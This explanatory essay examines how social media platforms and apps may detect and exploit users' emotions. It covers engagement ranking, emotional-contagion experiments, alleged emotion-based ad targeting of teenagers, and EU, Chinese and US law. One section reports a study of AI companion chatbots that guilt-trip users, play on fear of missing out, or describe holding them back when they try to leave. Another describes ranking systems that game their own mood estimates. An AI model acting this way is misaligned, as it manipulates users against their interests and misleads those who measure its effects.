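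A feed that provokes anger is harder to classify, because its designers may not want anyone to be angry. If a company deliberately promoted posts it expected to enrage Leila, this would be manipulation on both accounts. But a company might promote whatever people comment on, and find that much of it is infuriating. Susser and colleagues require the manipulator to hide the influence intentionally, so an unplanned side effect would not count. This case fits Klenk's definition better, because the company chooses posts for their effect on engagement, whether or not they give Leila a good reason to reply.

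A platform can manipulate users even when it is trying to help them take a break. A message telling Leila that she has been scrolling for an hour is open and gives her a reason to stop. But the platform could fill her feed with duller posts whenever it inferred that she was sad, so that she got bored and left. She might feel better afterwards, but she would believe that she had just lost interest. The platform would have manipulated her for her own good, as the friends did with their articles.

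Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. A common objection is that it undermines autonomy, which Farina describes as the capacity to check one's motives against one's own beliefs and desires. Emotions can help with this by showing people what matters to them. If a platform hid news of a rent increase to keep Leila calm, it might also keep her from doing anything about it.

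Farina accepts some influence on people's emotions if they would want the help, such as an app that warns them about a feeling they struggle to control. People who install the app one sec have asked for its interruptions, know what causes them and can remove the app. Teenagers who get a default reminder have not asked for it, but they can see it and usually dismiss it. Users cannot refuse or dismiss a hidden change to their feed.

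### How a ranking score can use emotion

Ranking systems usually predict how likely a user is to engage with each post. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A platform with emotion data could add another term to the score:

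Score = predicted engagement + w × predicted anger

The weight, w, determines how much predicted anger affects a post's ranking. A positive w promotes posts that are predicted to make the user angry, and a negative w demotes them. The table shows three invented posts that Leila might see, with both predictions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Predicted anger | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = +0.5 | Score if w = −0.5 |
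|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday pictures | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 (1st) | 0.50 (3rd) | 0.50 (1st) |
| Election argument | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 (2nd) | 0.85 (1st) | 0.05 (3rd) |
| News of a rent increase | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.60 (2nd) | 0.20 (2nd) |

With the positive weight, the election argument comes first and the holiday pictures last. Changing the sign of the weight reverses the whole order. Even a small weight can matter when posts have similar scores, and here any value above 0.0625 would put the argument ahead of the pictures.

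A negative weight is not always better for Leila. She may be glad to see fewer arguments, but the weight also lowers the score of the rent news from 0.40 to 0.20. In a feed with hundreds of posts, that could put the news too far down for her to find.

A platform can also promote anger without estimating it. Suppose Leila's four replies to an earlier argument raise the predicted engagement of the new argument from 0.45 to 0.55. The new argument now comes first even if w is zero, so a promise not to use emotion data in ranking would not stop a platform from profiting from anger. Leila also could not check the promise by looking at her feed, because she sees the order of the posts but not their scores.

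### When a good score stops meaning a good mood

A platform that tries to improve people's moods can end up raising only its estimates of those moods. Suppose it ranks posts by how much it expects each one to lift Leila's mood, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.36 with the real effects. In a simple statistical model, a post with a prediction three standard deviations above average will have a real effect only about 1.1 standard deviations above average (3 × 0.36). Choosing the posts with the highest predictions also tends to select those whose effects the software overestimates most.

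The problem gets worse if the system learns which posts improve the estimate. A real system that used the stress rule from Jain and colleagues' simulation could show Leila one long video, which she might leave running while she worried about something else. Her scrolling would fall and her viewing time would rise, so the system would record a recovery and be rewarded for reducing her stress. The platform would have little reason to notice the mistake, because the video would also increase engagement.

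Companies and ambitious users will also add cheerful words to their posts if such posts reach more people. A developer could check the emotion estimates by occasionally asking people how they feel some time after they have stopped scrolling, and keeping those answers out of the ranking system's training. The answers would take longer to collect than the software's scores, but would be harder to manipulate.

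### Facebook's contagion experiment

The best-known test of whether a feed changes emotions is the Facebook study that inspired McCarthy's *Facebook Mood Manipulator*. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English during one week in January 2012. Facebook hid a proportion of friends' posts containing positive words from some people, and a proportion of those containing negative words from others. For two comparison groups, it hid a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

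People who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words in every 10,000 they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words in every 10,000 and six more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations and the smallest was 0.001. If one person were picked at random from each group, an effect of 0.02 would mean that the person who saw fewer positive posts wrote less positively only about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect.

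The results count against the idea that friends' good news generally makes people miserable, since people wrote less cheerful posts when it was hidden. But this does not prove that their feelings changed, as they may only have matched the tone of the posts around them. The method was also crude, because it counted any post with at least one positive word as positive.

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found signs of the same effect without changing anyone's feed. It used rain as a natural experiment with data from millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. For each person it affected directly, rain changed the emotional expression of about one or two others. Kramer also worked on this study, which again measured what people wrote rather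 than how they felt.

The 2012 experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked participants for specific consent or let them opt out. Kramer and colleagues argued that users had agreed to research by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the project did not fall under its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. A month after publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, but that its methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

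Participants did not know that Facebook was changing the emotional balance of their feeds, so the experiment was a hidden influence of the kind Susser and colleagues describe. But Facebook chose participants at random rather than targeting people at weak moments.

### What engagement ranking does to anger

Facebook's researchers deliberately hid emotional posts, whereas Milli and colleagues examined an ordinary engagement-based ranking system. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel.

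*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses these data, describes a common objection to automated studies of ranking, that the system may only be reflecting what users have shown they want. Milli and colleagues partly answered it by comparing two feeds for the same person and asking, for each tweet, whether that person wanted to see more like it.

The next table shows the difference between the engagement-based feed and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement-based feed scored higher.

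| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that tweets expressed | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Whether readers wanted similar tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed made people angrier, especially about politics, and showed them political tweets that matched their stated preferences less well. It also raised happiness and anxiety by 0.12 standard deviations each, and sadness by 0.09. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feelings would bring them back to Twitter.

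These effects look much larger than Facebook's, but the studies measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings immediately after each tweet, while Facebook counted words over a week. People may also react more strongly when rating 20 tweets in a survey than when scrolling. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and their study tested the system Twitter used in early 2023.

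The study does not show that Twitter set out to make people angry. It describes a system that predicts engagement and has no term for emotion, like the ranking example with w set to zero. If manipulation has to be intentional, the result would be hard to call manipulation. Klenk's definition could still apply, particularly to a company that knows about the effect and leaves the system unchanged.

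Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets that each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement-based feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so giving people what they ask for may make a feed calmer without making it fairer to their opponents.

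### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of how hostile posts in real feeds affect users. The researchers built an extension that reordered posts on X without the company's help. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. The study included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the US election campaign in summer 2024. After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. *Science* published a later version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

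In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them than a comparison group. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys in the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported anger about 5 points lower and sadness about 4 points lower than the comparison group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and both feelings rose by similar amounts. Calm and excitement did not change significantly in either experiment.

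The emotional effects seem to have been brief. In a survey after the study, the groups did not differ significantly in how they said they had felt over the whole week. But their attitudes to the other party changed slightly. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards its supporters was 2.1 points higher among people who had seen fewer hostile posts and 2.5 points lower among those who had seen more. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in partisan hostility in the US.

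Participants had agreed to take part, but 74% said the extension did not affect their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a platform could make a similar change without most people noticing.

Neither experiment significantly changed the time people spent on X or how often they posted, replied, shared or liked posts. A platform might therefore be able to reduce anger without losing much engagement. However, the study could have missed small drops in use that would matter to a large company, and a week is too short to show whether people would eventually use X less. The participants used X on computers, and they already had political posts in their feeds, so the effects may be smaller for people who rarely see such posts.

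### Teenagers who felt "worthless"

In May 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document about young people, including some aged 14. According to Susser and colleagues, the newspaper claimed Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and other activity to work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". The document described how advertisers could reach them at vulnerable moments. Susser and colleagues call this practice "manipulative beyond any doubt", and say the only question is whether Facebook engaged in it.

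Facebook called the report misleading. It said that the analysis was meant to "help marketers understand how people express themselves on Facebook", was based on anonymous, aggregated data and had never been used to target adverts. It also said that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. The company did not deny in its response that such information could be used to influence vulnerable people, so users had to rely on its policy for protection.

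Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, gave a different account under oath to a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). According to Dataconomy's *Whistleblower* (2025), she told senators that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt "worthless or helpless or like a failure" and that it shared this information with advertisers. In one of her examples, a girl deletes a selfie and an advertiser sees this as a good time to sell her a beauty product (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*).

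Meta called Wynn-Williams's testimony "divorced from reality". A week after the hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the targeting of teenagers. Wynn-Williams left Facebook in 2017, so her evidence doesn't show what Meta does now. It covers roughly the same period as the leaked document and may not be independent of it.

People often treat these reports as proof that Facebook sold adverts to sad teenagers, but that combines several claims with different amounts of evidence.

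| Claim | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure | The leaked document and Wynn-Williams's testimony | No public test of accuracy |
| Facebook offered this information to advertisers | Wynn-Williams's testimony; the document described its use in advertising | Facebook denied offering tools to target emotional states |
| Advertisers used it to time adverts | Wynn-Williams's testimony that the company targeted teenagers | Facebook's denial, and no public campaign records |
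| The timing made teenagers buy more | Wynn-Williams's account of what advertisers believed | No public sales figures |

The deleted selfie example also shows that an advertiser may not need emotion recognition to reach girls who feel bad about their appearance. It could show beauty adverts after every deletion, though some would go to girls who deleted a selfie for another reason, such as a stranger in the background.

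### Companions that ask users to stay

AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, can appeal to emotions more directly than an advert can. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. In roughly 40% of cases, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to delay the user. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something interesting they would miss. Others ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

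The researchers then tested similar replies in experiments with about 3,300 US adults. The most effective replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. But people normally write very little after saying goodbye, so the increase may amount to only a few messages. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some presumably kept writing in order to object.

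The tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. A company that measured only conversation length would miss this and count the tactics as a success. One of the six apps used none of them, so a companion app evidently doesn't need them to function.

A user who reads "You're leaving already?" can see that the message is meant to get an answer, but may not realise that replying benefits the company. Susser and colleagues' account therefore does not clearly settle whether the message is manipulative. On Klenk's account, it is manipulative if the designers chose it because it kept people talking, whether or not those people had any reason to stay. The apps in the study needed only to recognise a goodbye. A companion app that also estimated loneliness could reserve its strongest appeals for the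 people least able to resist them.

### Small effects and large audiences

The strongest evidence that psychological targeting can sell products comes from research on personality, which changes much more slowly than mood. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported three advertising experiments that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. In one, a beauty retailer's adverts had separate versions for extraverts and introverts, and the researchers used people's likes to find audiences of each type. People who saw the version that matched their personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as those who saw the other version.

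However, the campaign led to only 390 purchases among the 3.1 million people it reached, or about one per 8,000 people, so even a large relative increase meant few extra sales. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Facebook had not shown the adverts at random. Within each audience, its system tried to show each advert to the people most likely to respond to it. The people who saw the matching version might therefore have already been more likely to buy, and the experiment could not separate this from the effect of the match.

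A later experiment on politics avoided this problem by assigning messages at random. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for more than 8,500 people, with some of the messages tailored using personal details. The messages changed people's views, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive overall than the others. Newer models may be better at tailoring, but the result still shows that being able to describe a person in detail does not prove that a company can control them. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, claimed to target voters' "inner demons". Susser and colleagues call its practices manipulative, but say that nobody knows how effective they were.

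None of these studies timed a message to a passing emotion. Moods might matter more than personality, because people who feel low may be less inclined to think a purchase through, or they might matter less, because many sad people put down the phone or ignore adverts. The studies of feeds show that a platform can affect emotions, but not that it can turn those emotions into purchases or votes.

Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects still matter on a large platform. They calculated that in early 2013 even their smallest effect, 0.001 standard deviations, would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in Facebook posts each day. The same reasoning applies to adverts. Suppose that showing an advert to people when they are sad raises sales from 10 to 12 for every 100,000 people who see it. If 50 million people see it, the advertiser gains 1,000 sales. The advertiser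 would therefore have good reason to time the advert this way, even though the timing would make no difference to almost every viewer.

The arithmetic in this argument is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the effect is real. If the increase from 10 to 12 comes from a flawed comparison, applying it to a larger audience produces a larger error. Some of the extra buyers might have bought the product a week later anyway. A large total also does not show that anyone was seriously harmed, since it could consist of many people feeling very slightly worse.

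An average can also hide larger effects on a few people. A change of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone shifted by that amount, or that one person in 50 shifted by a whole standard deviation and nobody else changed. The second would be much more worrying if those people were already depressed. The average results of Facebook's contagion experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

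Scale matters in politics too, because a small shift can decide a close election. Andalibi and Buss's interviewees named social and political control among the risks of emotion recognition. Companies can measure such risks by randomly switching mood-based targeting on or off and comparing what people buy, share or believe. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but they cannot see the mood estimate that led a platform to show someone an advert at a particular time.

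## What do the laws forbid, permit and require?

In workplaces and education, EU law bans software that infers emotions from faces, voices and other bodily signals. In other settings, it requires organisations using such software to tell the people they use it on. These rules probably do not cover estimates made from text or viewing history, so a webcam mood diary faces stricter AI rules than a platform that infers moods from ordinary activity. Data-protection and platform laws still limit what the platform can do with its estimates. China requires providers of AI companions to look for signs of distress in users, while the US relies on general consumer protection law and a growing number of state laws.

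### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data, such as facial images, result from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Software that estimates Leila's mood from the words in her diary probably doesn't meet this definition, even though it recognises emotion in the everyday sense.

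The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the definition to mean that software uses biometric data if it infers emotions from the way someone types, but not if it infers them from the typed text. An app could therefore fall under the rules if it inferred anger from a user hitting the keys harder than usual, but not if it inferred anger from the words "I'm furious".

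The draft's example of text analysis concerns the tone of an article, which is less personal than its author's mood. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices also treat inferring emotions from written text as outside the definition, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

Scrolling is harder to classify. The draft lists click patterns and eye tracking as behavioural biometrics, but when discussing software that sorts people into categories by their biometric data, it excludes sorting by social media activity. So a platform that estimates mood from likes and viewing time probably falls outside the definition, while one that measures the speed and pressure of each swipe may fall within it. Jain and colleagues' system, which measures how much people scroll, is close to the boundary.

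A tool that only detects an expression falls outside the rules. The European Commission's example is a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile. By that reasoning, SmileTracker could save a photo whenever it detected a smile without counting as emotion recognition, but BrowZen would count because it labels the face "happy". The Commission's draft also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness.

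One of the draft's examples closely resembles an emotion-feedback tool. A smartwatch measures the wearer's voice or heart rate, tells them whether they seem sad or bored, and suggests ways to feel better. The Commission considers this emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the result.

### The ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions. Workers and students often cannot refuse, and a wrong reading could lead to a lost job or a lower grade. The Act also cites the technology's shortcomings in reliability, specificity and generalisability, which are three of the four conditions Barrett and colleagues set for reading emotions from faces.

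The ban is broad in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Commission applies it to recruitment, university admissions, and any physical or virtual place where people work. The Dutch data-protection authority also applies it to working from home and distance learning.

The law allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission reads them narrowly. A therapeutic tool must be an approved medical device, and general monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify for an exception. An employer in the EU therefore could not lawfully give staff a webcam app that estimates their stress, even as a wellbeing benefit.

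The same employer could analyse the mood of its staff's emails without breaking this ban, which covers only biometric data. Data-protection and employment law would still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act does not distinguish mood from emotion, so it is unclear whether the ban covers software that detects only longer-lasting moods.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace covers a company's employees but not its customers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that detects a customer's emotions from voice messages or keystrokes. A social media platform may therefore infer its users' emotions from their faces if it meets the other legal requirements.

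### Manipulation that causes significant harm

A separate ban covers manipulation, whether or not it uses biometric data. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must be met:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
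- These techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban is wider than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. It also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, and influence that nobody intended. A system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data can be illegal even if its developer did not want this.

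The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that uses background sounds or images to make people so anxious that their behaviour causes significant harm. Advertising an expensive skin cream to Leila when she is sad would probably not meet this requirement, but an online casino might meet it by waiting until a gambler was desperate and then offering a bonus.

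It is less clear how the ban applies to small effects on many people. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that making millions of users slightly angrier harms them as a group. But the guidelines say authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violating them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

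Another ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm. The list does not include sadness or loneliness. If a platform targeted teenagers who felt worthless, as Wynn-Williams alleged Facebook had done, a regulator could rely on their age, but it could not do this if the platform targeted lonely adults.

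### Telling people, and the duties postponed to 2027

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, whether the software analyses them live or from a recording. Some uses in criminal investigations are exempt. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The notice must reach people no later than their first exposure. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes forms the Commission suggests, such as a pop-up before a game starts or a sign where cameras record faces. Giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful use legal. According to *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, this part of the Act requires organisations to say how the system operates but not why they use it, although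 data-protection law may require them to give reasons.

This duty falls on the "deployer", which McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* describes as an organisation, or a person acting professionally, that uses the system in its work. If Leila runs BrowZen at home for her own interest, she is not a deployer, so the Act does not require her to warn the flatmate who appears behind her. A company that runs a similar service on its own servers would probably have to inform her, and arguably the flatmate as well.

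The European Commission has published guidelines on this duty, but they do not bind courts. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The duty comes from the Act and did not depend on their adoption.

The AI Act also classes any emotion recognition it does not ban as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems have to assess and reduce risks, keep technical records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

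Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the high-risk requirements will apply to systems already in use before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore release a face-reading app in November 2027 and avoid them until it significantly changed the app's design.

The Act exempts some high-risk systems that perform only minor tasks, but a mood dashboard is unlikely to qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The European Commission describes profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health or behaviour. Estimating how Leila reacts to each post fits that description.

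National authorities enforce most of these rules, and anyone affected can complain to them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* reports that the European AI Office, part of the Commission, now has direct authority over AI features built into the largest platforms, in place of the national authorities.

### When a mood becomes sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to emotion data from any source, including text. An organisation that holds such data needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell people what it uses the data for. People can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. These rights matter because emotion labels are often wrong, though someone may find it hard to prove how they felt at a particular time.

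The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Organisations usually need explicit consent to use such data. Emotion is not a special category, so a single "sad" label after a film is probably ordinary personal data, but a record that a company uses to estimate someone's risk of depression is health data.

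Inferences can also turn ordinary data into sensitive data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It ruled that a partner's name could count as sensitive because it might reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, Leila's viewing history and mood log could need extra protection if together they suggested a miscarriage or how she votes.

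Biometric data are a special category under the GDPR only when an organisation uses them to identify someone. A webcam tool that labels a frown without identifying the person may therefore process biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission for relying on this difference, because the AI Act's preamble says its definition should be read in light of the GDPR's. If a court followed the preamble, many emotion-reading tools could fall outside the AI Act's rules because they never identify anyone.

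Data-protection authorities have acted against emotion recognition without settling whether emotion data are sensitive data under the GDPR. In 2022, the Hungarian authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several GDPR principles by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls, and ordered the bank to stop the emotion analysis. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, which suggests that a company cannot avoid the GDPR by showing that its emotion data are not sensitive.

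The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. Leila can record her own moods in a diary or with a program on her laptop without becoming legally responsible for data protection. The exemption does not extend to a company that receives her records.

### Limits on platforms and their adverts

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, limits how platforms can use these data for advertising. They may not show anyone adverts based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, or show adverts based on any profiling to people they are reasonably certain are under 18.

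The Digital Services Act's rule on advertising to minors covers mood. A platform that knows a girl is 15 may not use her deleted selfie to choose a beauty advert for her, whether or not the deletion counts as emotion data. Adults have less protection. The Act forbids a platform from targeting adverts at an adult because it infers she has a depressive illness, but not because it estimates that she is bored.

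The DSA also requires platforms to explain in their terms the main factors that determine what they recommend, so a platform that gave substantial weight to estimated anger should disclose this. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. They have to assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental wellbeing, including risks that come from the platform's design. This duty can apply to a feed that makes people miserable even if the platform has never tried to estimate their moods.

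In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA through features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission's reasoning suggests that even if a platform prompts users to take breaks, it must also change the features that make those prompts necessary.

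### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. EU consumer law already bans unfair commercial practices in general terms, and the Act would add rules on addictive features and the exploitation of vulnerability. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, so the Act does not yet bind anyone.

Existing consumer law can cover some of the same practices. In guidance from 2021, the Commission said continuing to scroll through a feed can count as a commercial decision, even though the user pays nothing. But authorities generally have to show in each case that a practice distorts people's choices. They also have to judge it by its effect on an average consumer, unless it targets a group such as children. Someone who is usually cautious but has just been bereaved does not fit easily into either category.

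For emotion data, the most important question is therefore whether the final law treats a temporary state as a vulnerability. If it covered only fixed traits such as age, it would leave much the same gap as the AI Act. If it also covered grief or loneliness, a company could break the law by timing adverts to those feelings, even if the adverts caused no significant harm. But a definition this broad could also cover adverts that people may want, such as a florist's adverts to bereaved people.

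During the 2025 consultation, before the Commission had published its text, business groups such as the technology association CCIA Europe argued that the GDPR, the DSA and consumer law already covered most of the problems and that the EU should enforce those laws first. Existing law does cover some of these problems, since the Commission was able to bring its case against TikTok without a new law. Consumer groups such as BEUC replied that enforcement was slow partly because the existing rules were vague, and that companies should have to show that their designs are fair.

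The two sides also disagree about what makes a feature addictive. Autoplay can keep someone watching longer than they intended, but it is convenient for someone listening to music while cooking. A ban would remove autoplay for both, while switching it off by default would let the cook turn it back on.

### China's rules for AI companions

China's measures on human-like AI services, published on 10 April 2026, require providers to detect users' emotional distress and intervene. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover systems that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. European law, by contrast, requires companies to disclose that they use emotion recognition and forbids it in some settings.

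A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. If a user talked about suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also proposed reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, with a simple timer like those on Instagram and TikTok.

Mandatory detection could help someone who would never look for a crisis line. It also means that users cannot have a companion that doesn't assess their feelings, and that the provider must process intimate conversations to comply with the law. As with OpenAI's alerts, many alarms would probably be false.

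In Europe, the same detector could avoid the AI Act's emotion recognition rules if it used only text. The European Commission says that text-based companions are not specifically classed as high-risk, but that companions that infer emotions from voice or video calls may be.

China's 2026 measures cover AI companions, not social media in general, so a Chinese video platform has no duty under them to find out whether a viewer is distressed unless it also offers a companion. Ordinary feeds fall under separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Those rules forbid designs that lead users into addiction and require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations.

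### Federal powers and state laws in the US

The US has no general federal privacy law and no federal law on emotion recognition. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, as it did when BetterHelp and Flo shared users' data. This power is easiest to use when a company has broken a promise. A company that openly says it estimates moods for advertising has not deceived anyone, so the commission would have to show that the practice is unfair. That requires substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits.

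The commission also enforces rules for particular kinds of data. Many health apps must notify users if they disclose health information without permission, even when no hacker is involved. Online services for children under 13 need a parent's consent to collect personal data. The federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors and insurers but usually not a mood tracker that someone downloads on their own.

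State laws on chatbots come closest to requiring break prompts. Since January 2026, California has required providers of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Since November 2025, New York has required providers to remind users of all ages every three hours that the companion is not human, but it does not require a break prompt. Both states also require providers to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

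Warnings on social media have met more legal resistance. A 2025 Minnesota law requires platforms to show a mental health warning each time someone opens them, starting on 1 July 2026. A California law will require warnings for minors from January 2027. After three hours of use, minors will see one that they cannot skip for 30 seconds. A Colorado law would require platforms to show minors a notice after an hour of use in a day or when they are on the platform late at night, but a federal judge blocked it in November 2025 because it probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. Platforms can add their own reminders voluntarily, but a government that requires them to display a message about health risks may have to defend that message in court.

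Some states protect emotion data through laws on sensitive information. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers information about mental health, including what a company infers from non-health data. Companies need consent to collect this information for anything beyond the service a person requested, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. Users can sue over violations. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data altogether.

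Illinois has two laws that could affect webcam tools. One requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The other, passed in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. An arrangement like ShuffleMe's, in which therapists gave patients software that read their faces, would therefore be hard to offer there.

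### Three tools under the same laws

Suppose Leila lives in the EU and three tools produce information about her feelings. A text-based extension runs entirely on her laptop and colours posts by tone. A webcam service sends pictures of her face to a company, which returns a daily report. Her social media platform estimates her mood from her likes, comments and viewing time, and uses the result to rank her feed. The last row of the table shows how US law would treat the same tools.

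| Rule | Text-based extension | Webcam service | Platform's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition under the AI Act | No | Yes | Probably not |
| AI Act duty to inform her | No | Yes, since August 2026 | Probably not |
| High-risk duties from December 2027 | No | Yes | Probably not |
| GDPR | Exempt while she uses it privately | Applies to the company | Applies to the platform |
| DSA | No | Not unless it is part of a platform | Yes |
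| Main US limits | False claims by the developer | False claims; state laws on face scans and health data | False claims; state laws on sensitive data |

The extension has the fewest legal duties because it labels posts instead of people and sends no data elsewhere. That would change if it used an outside classifier, as Affective Network did. The developer would then receive a record of what Leila was reading, along with posts by people who had never heard of the extension, and would need a legal basis for using both.

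The webcam company has to tell Leila that it is reading her emotions, and would be wise to get her explicit consent, because a report on her moods over several months may count as health data. The service would be illegal if her employer offered it to staff. Moving the analysis to her laptop would protect her privacy best, and would remove most of the company's duties under the GDPR, since it would no longer receive her data. The company would still have the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the European Commission considers it irrelevant whether anyone but the user sees the result.

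The platform could change her feed every evening based on her estimated mood without giving her the notice that the webcam company must provide. It would have to mention the estimate in its terms if it was one of the main factors in the ranking. It would also have to give her a copy of the data if she asked. On one of the largest platforms, she could choose a feed that does not use profiling. To use any of these rights, she would first have to suspect that the platform was estimating her mood, or read its terms closely.
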